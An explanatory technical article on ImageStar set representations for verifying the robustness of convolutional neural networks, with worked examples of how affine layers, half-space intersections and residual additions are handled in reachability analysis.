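# ImageStar sets for reachability analysis of convolutional neural networks

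## What a convolutional classifier computes and what it means to verify one

An ImageStar is a compact description of an infinite set of images. A program can pass the whole set through a convolutional neural network, layer by layer, and compute every output the network can produce for it. The aim is to prove that small changes to an image cannot change the label the network gives it, or to find a change that does. Hoang-Dung Tran, Stanley Bak, Weiming Xiang and Taylor T. Johnson introduced the representation in *Verification of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Using ImageStars* (2020). They implemented it in NNV (Neural Network Verification), an open-source MATLAB toolbox from Vanderbilt University. The tool is still in development, and *NNV3* (Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues, 2026) describes its latest version.

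### Images, layers and scores

A convolutional network takes a picture as input in the form of an array of numbers with a height, a width and a number of channels. A colour photograph has three channels (red, green and blue) and a grey one has one. An example is the grey image of size 4 × 4 × 1 with the rows [0 4 1 2], [2 3 0 1], [1 0 2 1] and [3 1 1 5].

A classifier is a chain of layers. Each layer computes a new array from the previous layer's output, and the last layer produces a numerical score for each class. The label is the class with the highest score. Many classifiers add a softmax step, which turns the scores into probabilities, but Tran and colleagues leave it out of their analysis because it does not change which class scores highest.

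The ImageStar method covers six kinds of layer. A convolutional layer slides a small grid of weights, called a filter, over the image. At each position it multiplies the pixels under the filter by the weights, sums the products and adds a constant, called the bias. An average pooling layer replaces each small window of pixels with its mean, so the top-left 2 × 2 window of the example (0, 4, 2, 3) becomes 2.25. Batch normalization shifts and rescales each channel by amounts fixed during training. A fully connected layer flattens the array into a list and computes each output as a weighted sum of all the entries plus a bias. Max pooling keeps only the largest pixel in each window, which is 4 in the top-left window. ReLU, the rectified linear unit, replaces every negative number with zero, so ReLU(x) = max(0, x).

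Convolution, average pooling, batch normalization and fully connected layers are all affine. Each computes f(x) = Wx + b for some fixed matrix W and fixed vector b, although a program normally wouldn't write out the matrix for a convolution. Affine functions are convenient for working with sets. If an image has the form c + αv, where c and v are fixed images and α is an unknown number, then f(c + αv) = f(c) + αWv, so computing f(c) and Wv gives the output for every value of α. For instance, if the pixel in row 1, column 2 of the example changes by some α between −2 and 2, the mean of the top-left window becomes 2.25 + α/4.

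Max pooling and ReLU layers are only piecewise linear, meaning that the input space divides into regions and the layer applies a different affine formula in each. For example, ReLU maps −2 to 0 and 2 to 2. An affine function with those values would map the midpoint of the inputs, 0, to the midpoint of the outputs, 1, but ReLU(0) is 0. When a set of images spans two regions, no single formula covers it, and this causes nearly all of the method's difficulty and running time. Tran, Yang and colleagues (2020) report in *NNV*, the paper presenting the whole tool, that max pooling and ReLU layers take most of the computation, while ImageStars handle the affine layers efficiently.

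### Why testing cannot settle the matter

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, chosen to make the network mislabel it even though a person sees the same picture. According to *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026), Szegedy and colleagues were the first to document the effect systematically, and they found that the same altered images often fool other networks too.

Training against such changes helps, but much of the weakness remains. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) reports results for four classifiers trained this way, on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. The attacker could change each colour value by at most 4/255 of its range. Swin-L, the best of the four, correctly labelled 79.7% of the unaltered photographs and 62.3% under AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks. ResNet-101 correctly labelled 71.0%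 and 42.2%, respectively.

Even the lower figures may be too high, because they count the photographs for which the attacks found no harmful change, and such a change may still exist. Checking every possible image is not feasible. These classifiers take inputs of 224 × 224 pixels with three channels, or 150,528 numbers. If each number can move up or down by as many as four whole steps, it has nine possible values, and the count of possible images has more than 143,000 digits. Verifiers usually let the pixels take any real value in the range, which makes the set of images infinite.

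Even a long, competent search can miss misclassified inputs that exist. In *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) trained 26 small networks to misclassify 260 inputs chosen in advance while behaving well on nearby inputs. They then ran strong attacks on the networks, including one that started from 1,000 random points and took 5,000 steps. The attacks missed 206 of the 260, although the inputs consisted of at most 75 numbers. On the two networks where the team measured it, the planted inputs lay on average less than a thousandth of a unit from the boundary between two labels, on a scale where the original inputs ran from −1 to 1. Because the team trained the networks to hide these inputs, the proportion missed does not show how often attacks fail on ordinary networks.

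### Robustness

Let I be a set of images and y their correct label, and write f_i(x) for the score that the network gives to class i on image x. The network is robust on I if f_y(x) > f_i(x) for every image x in I and every class i other than y. In other words, the margin between the correct class and its closest rival stays positive over the whole set. An image in I that breaks the condition is a counterexample. (Definitions differ slightly about ties. Zhou and colleagues require a strictly positive margin, whereas Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, accept a margin of zero.)

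The input set I usually contains every image that differs from a given photograph by at most ε at each pixel. ImageStars can represent any set described by linear constraints, such as the images in which only one pixel varies.

Robustness in this sense is a property of one network on one input set, so a proof for one photograph does not help prove robustness for another. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026), the report on the annual competition for verification tools, accordingly defines an instance as a network, a property and a time limit. A typical benchmark might pair one classifier with 100 images. When a paper reports that a method verified 88% of cases, the cases are input sets.

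### Reachable sets, exact and approximate

The reachable set of a network is the set of all outputs it produces from the input set. Tran and colleagues define it one layer at a time. For layers L₁, …, Lₙ:

R₁ = { L₁(x) : x ∈ I }, R₂ = { L₂(z) : z ∈ R₁ }, and so on up to Rₙ = { Lₙ(z) : z ∈ Rₙ₋₁ }.

The last set, Rₙ, contains every list of scores that the network can give for an image in I. The network is robust on I exactly when y has the largest score in every list. With this definition, a verifier needs only one rule for each kind of layer and can apply the rules in sequence to a network of any depth.

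An exact analysis computes Rₙ itself, usually as a union of many simpler sets, because the piecewise-linear layers force it to treat different parts of the input set separately. An over-approximate analysis computes one simpler set that contains Rₙ and possibly more. If the correct class has the highest score everywhere in this larger set, it also has the highest score everywhere in Rₙ, which completes the proof. Otherwise the result is inconclusive, because the scores that fail the test may be ones the network never produces.

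A verifier is sound if the network is robust whenever the verifier reports that it is, and complete if it reports robustness whenever the network is robust. Exact analysis is both sound and complete, while over-approximation is only sound. With exact analysis, NNV returns "safe", or "unsafe" together with a set of counterexamples. With over-approximation, it can prove safety. If the proof fails, it tries sample inputs to look for a counterexample and returns "unknown" if it finds none.

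Complete verification can take a long time. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) notes that the decision problem is NP-complete for the most popular kinds of network and property, which means that no known algorithm avoids exponential running time in the worst case. In their paper on the tool, Tran and colleagues checked one safety property on 45 small networks for aircraft collision avoidance. Exact analysis decided all 45 cases in 1,371 seconds. Over-approximation took 52 seconds, but it proved only 29 networks safe and left 16 undecided.

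"Exact" verification is exact in real arithmetic, but computers use floating-point arithmetic, which rounds. In double precision, 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ can come out as 0 or 1 depending on the order of the operations. Szász and colleagues used such effects to build networks that behave differently on a particular machine than they do in real arithmetic, and every verifier they tested gave wrong results. They designed those networks to be malicious, but the gap exists for other networks too, because a proof covers the mathematical function and the running program only approximates it. Programming errors can also make a verifier wrong even when its method is sound. Using planted counterexamples, Zhou and colleagues found that two leading verifiers, α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT, had certified networks that were not robust. The cause was a shared library that mishandled average pooling when the windows overlapped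 or left gaps, which its developers have since fixed.

### Linear programs

To check whether the correct class always has the highest score, a verifier has to find the smallest margin over an infinite set. When linear constraints describe the set and the margin is an affine function of the unknowns, this is a linear program (LP), a problem of maximizing or minimizing a linear function under linear constraints.

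Suppose two unknowns, α₁ and α₂, describe the input set, with the constraints −1 ≤ α₁ ≤ 1, −1 ≤ α₂ ≤ 1 and α₁ + α₂ ≤ 1. Suppose also that the correct class leads some rival by 4 − 3α₁ − 2α₂. The constraints cut out a square with one corner missing. A linear function on a bounded region of this kind always reaches its minimum at a corner, so five values are enough:

| Corner (α₁, α₂) | Lead over the rival |
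|---|---|
| (−1, −1) | 9 |
| (1, −1) | 3 |
| (1, 0) | 1 |
| (0, 1) | 2 |
| (−1, 1) | 5 |

The smallest lead is 1, so the rival class never has the higher score in the set. With hundreds of unknowns, there are too many corners to list, but LP solvers find the one with the smallest lead without checking them all.

Without the constraint α₁ + α₂ ≤ 1, the region becomes the full square, which includes the corner (1, 1), where the lead is 4 − 3 − 2 = −1. The square is an over-approximation of the true set. It is simpler to work with because each unknown has its own range, so the minimum lead can be found without a solver. But because the lead is negative at that corner, the square can't be used to prove that the lead is positive throughout the true set, even though it is.

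Solvers also detect when no point satisfies the constraints. For example, the program has no solution if we add to the three original constraints the requirement that the rival at least tie, 3α₁ + 2α₂ ≥ 4. A verifier can use such checks to discard cases that cannot occur.

### From star sets to images

ImageStars are based on the generalized star set, or star, which represents a set of vectors. A star consists of a centre c, basis vectors v₁, …, vₘ and a predicate, which is a list of linear constraints Cα ≤ d on the weights α₁, …, αₘ. It contains all vectors c + α₁v₁ + … + αₘvₘ whose weights satisfy the predicate. Any set defined by linear constraints is a star, with the origin as its centre, the unit vectors as its basis and the original constraints as its predicate. Bak and Duggirala (2017), in *Simulation-Equivalent Reachability of Large Linear Systems with Inputs*, used stars to check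 control systems, where, as with networks, testing can miss unsafe behaviour because the space of possible inputs is so large. *Star-Based Reachability Analysis of Deep Neural Networks*, by Tran, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues, applied stars to networks made of fully connected and ReLU layers. Stars suit these networks because two operations are simple. An affine layer x ↦ Wx + b changes the centre to Wc + b and each basis vector to Wvᵢ, and leaves the predicate unchanged. Cutting a star along a plane, for instance to keep only the part where one coordinate is positive, only adds one constraint to the predicate. The affine step requires heavy computation with general polyhedra, which describe the same sets directly by their constraints. In the team's experiments on the collision-avoidance networks, the exact star method was on average more than 70 times faster than an exact method based on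 polyhedra.

A star set would have to flatten an image into a single vector, although convolution and pooling work on neighbouring pixels. An ImageStar keeps the image's height, width and channels by using whole images in place of the centre and basis vectors. Tumlin and colleagues now define both as instances of one template, differing only in array shape.

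## The ImageStar: an anchor image, generator images and linear constraints

An ImageStar has three parts, ⟨c, V, P⟩. The anchor image c is a fixed image with height h, width w and nc channels. V is a list of generator images v₁, …, vₘ of the same size. The predicate P is a condition on m unknown weights α₁, …, αₘ, the predicate variables. Together they describe the set of all images

x = c + α₁v₁ + … + αₘvₘ, where α₁, …, αₘ satisfy P.

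Tran and colleagues define P as any condition that is true or false for a given choice of weights. They then restrict it to linear constraints, written Cα ≤ d, so that a verifier can answer questions about the set with linear programs. α is the column of m weights, C is a matrix with m columns and one row per constraint, and d is a column with one number per constraint.

The 4 × 4 grey image from the previous section, with the pixel in row 1, column 2 disturbed by α, needs a single generator image:

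```
anchor image c         generator image v₁

0  4  1  2             0  1  0  0
2  3  0  1             0  0  0  0
1  0  2  1             0  0  0  0
3  1  1  5             0  0  0  0
```

The two constraints are α ≤ 2 and −α ≤ 2, so C is the column (1, −1) and d is the column (2, 2). Setting α = 1.5 gives the image whose first row is [0 5.5 1 2] and whose other rows match the anchor. Over the whole set, the disturbed pixel ranges from 2 to 6.

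Other choices describe the same set. The generator could contain a 2 instead of the 1, with −1 ≤ α ≤ 1, or the anchor could have a 2 at the disturbed pixel, with 0 ≤ α ≤ 4. The anchor doesn't have to belong to the set. With the constraints 1 ≤ α ≤ 2, the disturbed pixel would lie between 5 and 6 in every image of the set, although it is 4 in the anchor.

Programs store the images together in a four-dimensional array called the basis array. Tran and colleagues first define it as the m generators alone, with size h × w × nc × m, but their algorithms also store the anchor before the generators, which makes the size h × w × nc × (m + 1). In the example, the array with the anchor has size 4 × 4 × 1 × 2 and holds 32 numbers.

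### Encoding common input sets

In the usual input set, every pixel can change by up to ε. Each pixel then needs its own generator, with a 1 at that pixel and 0 elsewhere, and the constraints −ε ≤ αᵢ ≤ ε. If all 16 pixels of the example could change, the ImageStar would have 16 generators and 32 constraints. A 28 × 28 image from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, needs 784 generators, and a 224 × 224 photograph with three colour channels needs 150,528. Every generator is a full-sized image, so the basis array for the photograph would hold about 22.7 billion numbers, nearly all zero.

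Pixels must also stay within their legal range. NNV's *Semantic Segmentation*, a tutorial on networks that label every pixel of an image, uses pixel values from 0 to 1 and ε = 0.005. Its code computes the darkest and brightest allowed images, clips their pixel values to between 0 and 1, and builds the ImageStar from them. A black pixel can therefore vary from 0 to 0.005, instead of from −0.005 to 0.005. One way to encode such a range is to put its midpoint in the anchor and half its width in the generator (both 0.0025 here) and require −1 ≤ αᵢ ≤ 1.

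An ImageStar needs fewer generators when only some pixels change. Tran and colleagues test their digit classifiers with a "brightening attack", which in this case darkens pixels. On a scale from 0 to 255, each pixel at or above a threshold can take any value from 0 to δ times its original value. With thresholds of 250, 245 and 240, the attack changes 15, 21 and 25 pixels on average, and the ImageStar needs one generator for each. Changing δ changes the range of each weight but not the number of generators. If δ is 0.01, a white pixel of 255 ends up between 0 and 2.55, so the input set does not contain the original image. A smaller δ shrinks the set by forcing the attacked pixels closer to black.

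In these examples each constraint involves one weight, but a constraint can also link several. For example, α₁ − α₂ ≤ 0.1 and α₂ − α₁ ≤ 0.1 make two neighbouring pixels change by similar amounts. Constraints can also limit the total absolute change across all pixels. This requires two generators per pixel, one to brighten it and one to darken it, with every weight at least zero and the sum of the weights no greater than the limit. For an MNIST digit, this gives 1,568 generators and 1,569 constraints.

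At the other extreme, one generator can change the whole image. A uniform change in brightness needs only a generator with a 1 at every position. Tran and colleagues use a less regular generator in their tests on large photographs. They run DeepFool, an attack that searches for a small change that makes the network mislabel an image. The original image is the anchor, and the altered image minus the original is the generator. The constraint l ≤ α ≤ l + δₘₐₓ limits the set to images between fractions l and l + δₘₐₓ of the way from the original to the altered image. In some tests l is 0.98 and δₘₐₓ is 2 × 10⁻⁷, so the set covers one five-millionth of that path. Any of the 150,528 numbers in the image can vary, but a single α controls them all, so a proof of robustness on this set applies only to a short piece of one line and not to other images near the photograph.

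### Images generated from a physical state

Some input sets are more naturally described by physical states than by pixels. In *Deterministic World Models for Verification of Closed-loop Vision-based Systems*, Geng, Zhou and colleagues (2025) study controllers that choose actions from camera images. They want to know what happens for a range of physical states, such as a pendulum with an angle between 0.81 and 0.82 and an angular velocity between 0.040 and 0.041. No formula gives the camera image for each state, so they train a decoder, a network that takes the state and outputs a 96 × 96 grey image.

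The set of states is an ordinary star. Geng and colleagues pass it through the decoder layer by layer, exactly for the affine layers and with an over-approximation for activation functions such as ReLU. The result is an ImageStar, which they use as the input set for the controller. For the pendulum, the calculation starts with two predicate variables, although an image has 9,216 pixels. Over-approximating the activation functions adds more variables. Earlier camera models of this type also took random numbers as inputs. A verifier has to let those numbers vary too, which made the pixel ranges much wider in the team's comparison.

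The ImageStar contains every image that the decoder can produce from the given states, along with some that it can't. It may still miss the true camera images if the decoder is inaccurate. For a pole-balancing task, Geng and colleagues statistically bound how far the states reached with the decoder's images can differ, during a run, from those reached with the true images. The bound, which should hold in at least 95% of runs, is 0.093 for their decoder and 1.472 for the earlier type of model. A proof based on such an ImageStar therefore applies to the decoder's images, and only the statistical bound relates it to the real camera.

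### What linear constraints cannot describe

The NNV documentation page *Set Representations* describes a star as a convex polytope, which means that it has flat faces and contains every image on the line segment between any two of its images. Many plausible input sets are not convex polytopes.

For images with two or more pixels, an ImageStar cannot exactly represent a Euclidean ball, the set of images for which the squared pixel changes add up to at most r². The ball's boundary is curved, and no finite list of linear constraints can reproduce it. An ImageStar can enclose the ball, most simply in the box where each pixel changes by up to r, but this box is a loose approximation in high dimensions. For a 784-pixel image, the corners of the box are √784 = 28 times as far from the centre as the surface of the ball. Further constraints can cut off corners, but they make the predicate longer.

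An ImageStar is convex, so it cannot represent every set of images exactly. Suppose an attacker can change only one pixel of the 4 × 4 example, chosen freely, by up to 2. The set of possible images then includes one with the first pixel raised by 2 and another with the second pixel raised by 2. The image halfway between them has both pixels raised by 1, so it is outside the set. A verifier can still represent the set exactly with 16 ImageStars, one for each pixel.

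Rotations are harder because each pixel's value is a nonlinear function of the angle, so the rotated versions of a photograph generally lie along a curve. *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (2025) describes an earlier method, Semantify-NN, which builds transformations such as rotation and translation into the network and treats their parameters as inputs. This lets ordinary verification tools be reused, but the bounds they compute through the transformation are often too loose to be useful.

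### Why the images keep their shape

A flattened ImageStar is an ordinary star that describes the same set, so the reason to keep the images' shape is purely computational.

The first convolution in VGG16, a large image classifier that Tran and colleagues analyse, shows how wasteful flattening is. The layer turns an array of 224 × 224 × 3 numbers into one of 224 × 224 × 64. Written as a matrix acting on flattened images, it has 150,528 columns and 3,211,264 rows, or about 483 billion entries. Yet the layer has only 64 filters of size 3 × 3 × 3, with 1,728 weights in total. Each output depends on at most 27 inputs, so more than 99.98% of the matrix is zero. A sparse matrix format would leave out the zeros but still store nearly 87 million entries, all copies of the same 1,728 weights.

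An ImageStar keeps the images in their original shape, so convolution needs no matrix. According to NNV's *ImageStar & VolumeStar*, the program convolves the anchor and each generator separately and leaves the constraints unchanged, so an ImageStar with m generators takes m + 1 convolutions. Earlier work on control systems uses the same idea. *Parsimonious, Simulation based Verification of Linear Systems* (Duggirala and Viswanathan, 2016) checks a linear system with n variables by running n + 1 simulations and combining the results.

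This also means a verifier can use existing software for the convolution. In the 2020 experiments, NNV used functions from MatConvNet, a MATLAB library for convolutional networks. According to *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (2024), another verifier, nnenum, uses the ImageStar method for all linear layers that the ONNX runtime supports. The ONNX runtime is a widely used program for running trained networks, so nnenum can handle convolutions with any stride, padding or filter size without implementing each one.

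Flattening can still save memory when the generators are mostly zeros. In *StarV* (2025), Tran, Choi and colleagues store the images as sparse columns. But flattening disrupts the spatial relationships between pixels, so their program has to shift the stored indices to restore them.

### Half-spaces, emptiness and pixel ranges

A verifier repeatedly needs to select the part of an ImageStar that satisfies some linear inequality. The images that satisfy one such inequality form a half-space. In general it has the form g · x ≤ b, where g is an array of coefficients, and g · x means multiplying each pixel by its coefficient and adding up the products. Substituting the formula for x gives

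(g · v₁)α₁ + … + (g · vₘ)αₘ ≤ b − g · c.

This is one more linear constraint on the predicate variables, so the program appends one row to C and one number to d and leaves the images unchanged.

In the 4 × 4 example, the pixel directly below the disturbed pixel is 3. The disturbed pixel is no larger than this when 4 + α ≤ 3, or α ≤ −1. Adding this constraint changes C to the column (1, −1, 1) and d to (2, 2, −1), which leaves the images with −2 ≤ α ≤ −1. Max pooling relies on this type of comparison between pixels.

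Some intersections contain no images. For example, requiring the disturbed pixel to be no larger than its right-hand neighbour, which is 1, gives 4 + α ≤ 1, or α ≤ −3, which contradicts α ≥ −2. An ImageStar is empty exactly when no weights satisfy its predicate, so an LP solver can test for emptiness from the predicate alone. NNV's *Star Set Reachability* describes the same test at the end of a network. NNV intersects each output set with the half-space of unsafe outputs, and the property holds if every intersection is empty.

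The third basic operation finds the range of a pixel. The pixel at position p has the value c(p) + α₁v₁(p) + … + αₘvₘ(p), which is an affine function of the predicate variables. Two linear programs, both subject to Cα ≤ d, find the minimum and maximum of this value. For the disturbed pixel in the example, these are 2 and 6.

A faster estimate uses only the range of each predicate variable and ignores any constraint that links the variables. In the earlier linear-programming example, α₁ and α₂ each lay between −1 and 1 and also had to satisfy α₁ + α₂ ≤ 1. A pixel with the value 3 + α₁ + α₂ then has the exact range 1 to 4, but the estimate gives 1 to 5 because it ignores the limit on the sum. The estimated range always contains the exact one, so it is safe to use. NNV offers both methods because solving two linear programs for every pixel of a large layer takes a long time.

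### How shared variables preserve dependence

Keeping only the range of each pixel and discarding the generators loses nothing for an input set in which every pixel varies independently. After the first layer, however, neighbouring outputs usually depend on some of the same inputs, and separate ranges do not record how those outputs vary together.

Suppose an average pooling layer with overlapping 2 × 2 windows processes the 4 × 4 example. The mean of the top-left window is again 2.25 + α/4. The window one column to the right contains 4 + α, 1, 3 and 0, and its mean is 2 + α/4. Both outputs contain the same α, so the first is always 0.25 larger.

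The two outputs range from 1.75 to 2.75 and from 1.5 to 2.5. If a later layer subtracted the second output from the first and applied ReLU, a verifier that had kept only these ranges would have to allow for any difference from −0.75 to 1.25, including negative values that ReLU would set to zero. With the ImageStar, the verifier can compute that the difference is always 0.25, so ReLU does not change it.

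The shared variables also connect the outputs to the inputs. When α is −2, the two outputs are 1.75 and 1.5, and the disturbed pixel in the original image is 2. If exact analysis finds values of the variables that lead to a wrong label, a verifier can substitute them into the input ImageStar to obtain an image that the network mislabels.

Zonotopes, another common set representation in verification, also have a centre and generators with shared variables, but their only constraints are −1 ≤ αᵢ ≤ 1. They therefore generally can't represent the intersection of a set with a half-space exactly.

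## Convolution, average pooling, batch normalization and fully connected layers

Convolution, average pooling, batch normalization and fully connected layers are all affine, so one short proof covers them. Write the layer as f(x) = Lx + b, where L is linear and b is a fixed array. Every image in the ImageStar ⟨c, V, P⟩ has the form c + α₁v₁ + … + αₘvₘ for some weights that satisfy P. Because L is linear, it acts on each term separately:

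f(c + α₁v₁ + … + αₘvₘ) = (Lc + b) + α₁Lv₁ + … + αₘLvₘ.

The term in brackets is f(c), so the output belongs to the ImageStar ⟨f(c), LV, P⟩, where LV is the list Lv₁, …, Lvₘ. Conversely, any image in ⟨f(c), LV, P⟩ comes from weights that satisfy P. The same weights give an image in the input set, and by the equation, the layer maps that input image to the given image in ⟨f(c), LV, P⟩. The new ImageStar therefore contains all of the layer's outputs and nothing else, so it is the exact reachable set.

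The bias b applies only to the anchor. A generator is a difference between two images, and the bias cancels in the difference between their outputs: f(c + v) − f(c) = Lv. Applying the complete layer, including the bias, to each generator would shift the outputs by an extra (α₁ + … + αₘ)b. VeriVITAL's *Adding New Set Types*, a guide to extending NNV, contains a simplified version of the correct code. The code multiplies the whole basis array by the weight matrix, adds the bias to the first column, which holds the anchor, and copies C and d unchanged.

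The output is again an ImageStar, so the next layer can take it as input. Any run of consecutive affine layers stays exact.

### Convolution

A convolutional layer has three settings besides its weights and biases. The stride S is the distance the filter moves between positions. Padding surrounds the image with extra rows and columns, usually of zeros. The dilation factor D spaces out the filter, so that with D = 2 neighbouring weights act on pixels two apart. If x is the padded image, filter k computes the output pixel in row i and column j as

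y(i, j, k) = b(k) + Σ W(p, q, r, k) · x(S(i − 1) + D(p − 1) + 1, S(j − 1) + D(q − 1) + 1, r),

where the sum runs over the filter's rows p, its columns q and the channels r. Whatever the settings, each output is a weighted sum of input pixels plus a constant, so the layer is affine. Tran and colleagues accordingly compute the new anchor by ordinary convolution, and each new generator by the same convolution with zero bias.

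They illustrate this on the 4 × 4 grey image, using a single filter with rows [1 1] and [−1 0], bias −1, stride 2, no padding and no dilation (D = 1). The top-left window of the anchor contains 0, 4, 2 and 3, which gives 0 + 4 − 2 − 1 = 1. The other three windows give 2, −3 and 1. In the generator, the only non-zero pixel meets a weight of 1:

```
new anchor image       new generator image

 1   2                  1   0
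-3   1                  0   0
```

The reachable set therefore consists of the images with rows [1 + α, 2] and [−3, 1], where −2 ≤ α ≤ 2. For example, when α = 1.5, the disturbed pixel is 5.5, and convolving that image directly gives 0 + 5.5 − 2 − 1 = 2.5 in the top-left window, which equals 1 + α. If the program had wrongly added the bias to the generator too, the generator would have rows [0 −1] and [−1 −1]. The top-left output would then stay at 1 for every α, and the three outputs that should be constant would vary.

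The stride, padding and dilation determine where α appears in the output. With stride 1, the output is 3 × 3 and the disturbed pixel falls in two windows, both of which give 1 + α. With stride 2 and a border of zeros one pixel wide, the output is also 3 × 3, but the filter multiplies the disturbed pixel by −1, which gives −5 − α. With stride 1, dilation 2 and no padding, the filter reads the corners of a 3 × 3 area, and the output has rows [−1, 5 + α] and [−2, 2]. In each case, the program applies the layer's convolution to the anchor and the generator.

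A generator can also become zero. Suppose the disturbance affected the pixel in row 2, column 2 instead. The original stride-2 layer multiplies that pixel by 0, so the new generator contains only zeros and the layer produces the same output for every image in the set. The proof still holds because it doesn't require L to be invertible.

### Average pooling and batch normalization

Average pooling is a convolution that treats each channel separately, with equal weights and no bias. The program therefore applies the same operation to the anchor and the generators. In the example, with 2 × 2 windows and stride 2, the anchor's averages are 2.25, 1, 1.25 and 2.25, and the generator adds 0.25α to the top-left average.

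Batch normalization rescales each channel using the channel's mean μ and variance σ²:

y = γ(x − μ)/√(σ² + ε) + β.

The scale γ and offset β come from training, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero (unrelated to the ε that bounds pixel changes). During training, μ and σ² depend on the images the network is processing, so the operation is not affine. During inference, when the trained network classifies new images, the layer uses fixed values from the training set. With s = γ/√(σ² + ε), the formula becomes y = sx + (β − sμ). The rule for an ImageStar follows directly:

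c′ = sc + β − sμ, vᵢ′ = svᵢ, with the predicate unchanged.

Suppose batch normalization follows the convolution in the example, with μ = 1, σ² + ε = 4, γ = 1 and β = 0.5. The scale s is 1/2 and the shift is 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, so the layer halves both the anchor and the generator. If β were 1, the shift would be 0.5, which would raise all four anchor pixels by 0.5 without changing the generator.

| Output pixel | Average pooling of the image | Convolution of the image | Convolution, then batch normalization |
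|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 2.25 + 0.25α | 1 + α | 0.5 + 0.5α |
| Top right | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Bottom left | 1.25 | −3 | −1.5 |
| Bottom right | 2.25 | 1 | 0.5 |

A program can also merge the two layers before the analysis starts, because the composition of two affine functions is affine. In this example, a single convolution with filter rows [0.5 0.5] and [−0.5 0] and bias −0.5 gives the numbers in the last column in one step.

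### Fully connected layers

A fully connected layer takes a vector as input, so the program first flattens the anchor and each generator in the same pixel order. It then multiplies each vector by the weight matrix W and adds the bias only to the anchor's result. For images of size h × w × nc, W has h · w · nc columns.

Suppose the example network ends with a layer that computes two class scores from the batch-normalized pixels, read row by row. Let the first score have weights (1, 0, 0, 1) and bias 1, and the second have weights (0.5, 0, −0.5, 0) and bias 0. The flattened anchor is (0.5, 1, −1.5, 0.5) and the flattened generator is (0.5, 0, 0, 0), so the scores are

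- first class: 0.5 + 0.5 + 1 + 0.5α = 2 + 0.5α;
- second class: 0.25 + 0.75 + 0.25α = 1 + 0.25α.

The first score ranges from 1 to 3 and the second from 0.5 to 1.5. These ranges overlap, but the difference between the scores is 1 + 0.25α, which is always at least 0.5. The network therefore assigns every image in the set to the first class. At α = −2, the disturbed pixel is 2, the convolution gives −1, 2, −3 and 1, batch normalization halves these, and the scores are 1 and 0.5.

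This small network has no ReLU or max pooling layers, so it is a single affine function. Real classifiers include these nonlinear layers because a chain of affine layers can compute only what a single affine layer can.

### The cost of an affine layer

Applying an affine layer to an ImageStar takes one pass for the anchor and one for each generator. It doesn't split the set, add predicate variables or constraints, or require linear programs. According to *Star Set Based Reachability Analysis of Neural Networks with Differing Layers* (Masara, 2023), there is no known polynomial-time algorithm for applying an affine map to general polyhedra.

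The passes are independent of each other, and the basis array has the same layout as a batch of images, so a deep-learning library can process many generators at once. The width of the perturbation doesn't affect the amount of computation. If the disturbance in the example ranged from −200 to 200 instead of −2 to 2, only the numbers in d would change, and they aren't used in the affine layers' calculations.

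The amount of computation depends heavily on the number of generators. The first convolution of VGG16 takes about 87 million multiplications per pass. A DeepFool input set with one generator needs two passes, or about 173 million multiplications. If all 150,528 input numbers can vary independently, the layer needs 150,529 passes, or about 13 trillion multiplications.

Memory grows in the same way. When each input number has its own generator, with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, convolving that generator gives one column of the layer's matrix. Together, the new generators contain all 483 billion entries of the matrix that the ImageStar was meant to avoid. They would occupy about 1.9 terabytes in single precision, unless the program stored only the non-zero values. The ImageStar's advantage over a flattened star with a dense matrix is therefore largest when the set has few generators.

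### Transposed and dilated convolution

Classifiers usually shrink an image as it passes through the layers. Segmentation networks have to enlarge it again, often with transposed convolution. This layer multiplies the whole filter by each input pixel and places the results in a larger output, adding them where they overlap. Batra's lecture slides describe discrete convolution as multiplication by a Toeplitz matrix, in which every diagonal repeats one number. Transposed convolution multiplies by the transpose of a convolution's matrix, which gives it its name and makes it linear too, apart from any bias.

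If a transposed convolution with the same filter, stride 2 and no bias follows the example's convolution, it turns the top-left pixel 1 + α into a 2 × 2 block with rows [1 + α, 1 + α] and [−1 − α, 0]. The other three pixels produce constant blocks. The result is a 4 × 4 ImageStar whose generator contains the filter in its top-left corner and zeros elsewhere. The transposed convolution does not restore the original image, because transposing a matrix does not invert it in general.

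Segmentation networks also use dilated convolution, which lets a filter cover a wider area without more weights. It needs no new rule, as the earlier example with dilation 2 shows. *Robustness Verification of Semantic Segmentation Neural Networks Using Relaxed Reachability* extends the star method to networks with dilated and transposed convolution. In its experiments, networks that shrank images with average pooling, enlarged them with transposed convolution and had as few ReLU layers as possible were accurate, more robust and easier to verify. Designers can therefore make a network easier to verify by choosing affine layers where these perform well enough.

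### Residual additions

Many deep networks contain residual blocks. As Masara describes them, a residual block passes its input through a branch of several layers, then adds the branch's output to the original input. The addition works pixel by pixel, so the two arrays must have the same size. MathWorks' *Addition Layer* documents this operation for MATLAB's deep learning software.

If both arrays are ImageStars with the same predicate variables and predicate, their anchors are c and c′ and their generators are vᵢ and vᵢ′, the sum is

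⟨c + c′, {v₁ + v₁′, …, vₘ + vₘ′}, P⟩.

This addition is exact because the same α describes both the branch's output and the input that skips the branch. Suppose a branch multiplies its input by −0.5. For the pixel 1 + α from the convolution example, the block outputs (1 + α) + (−0.5 − 0.5α) = 0.5 + 0.5α, which ranges from −0.5 to 1.5.

A program that treated the arrays as unrelated would instead compute their Minkowski sum, the set of all sums of one element from each set. *Robustness of Safety for Linear Dynamical Systems* (2021) computes this sum for stars by adding the anchors, joining the lists of generators, and combining the two predicates with separate variables. In the example, the branch output would become −0.5 − 0.5α′, where α′ has the same range as α but can take a different value. The result would range from −2.5 to 3.5, three times the true width, and would include outputs that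 require the disturbed pixel to have two values at once.

The Minkowski sum is the right operation when the two quantities are independent, such as the state of a control system and an outside disturbance. However, *BDD for Complete Characterization of a Safety Violation in Linear Systems* (2023) notes that each sum increases the number of variables and constraints in the representation. In a residual network, taking a Minkowski sum at every block would add variables and constraints each time and also make the result less precise.

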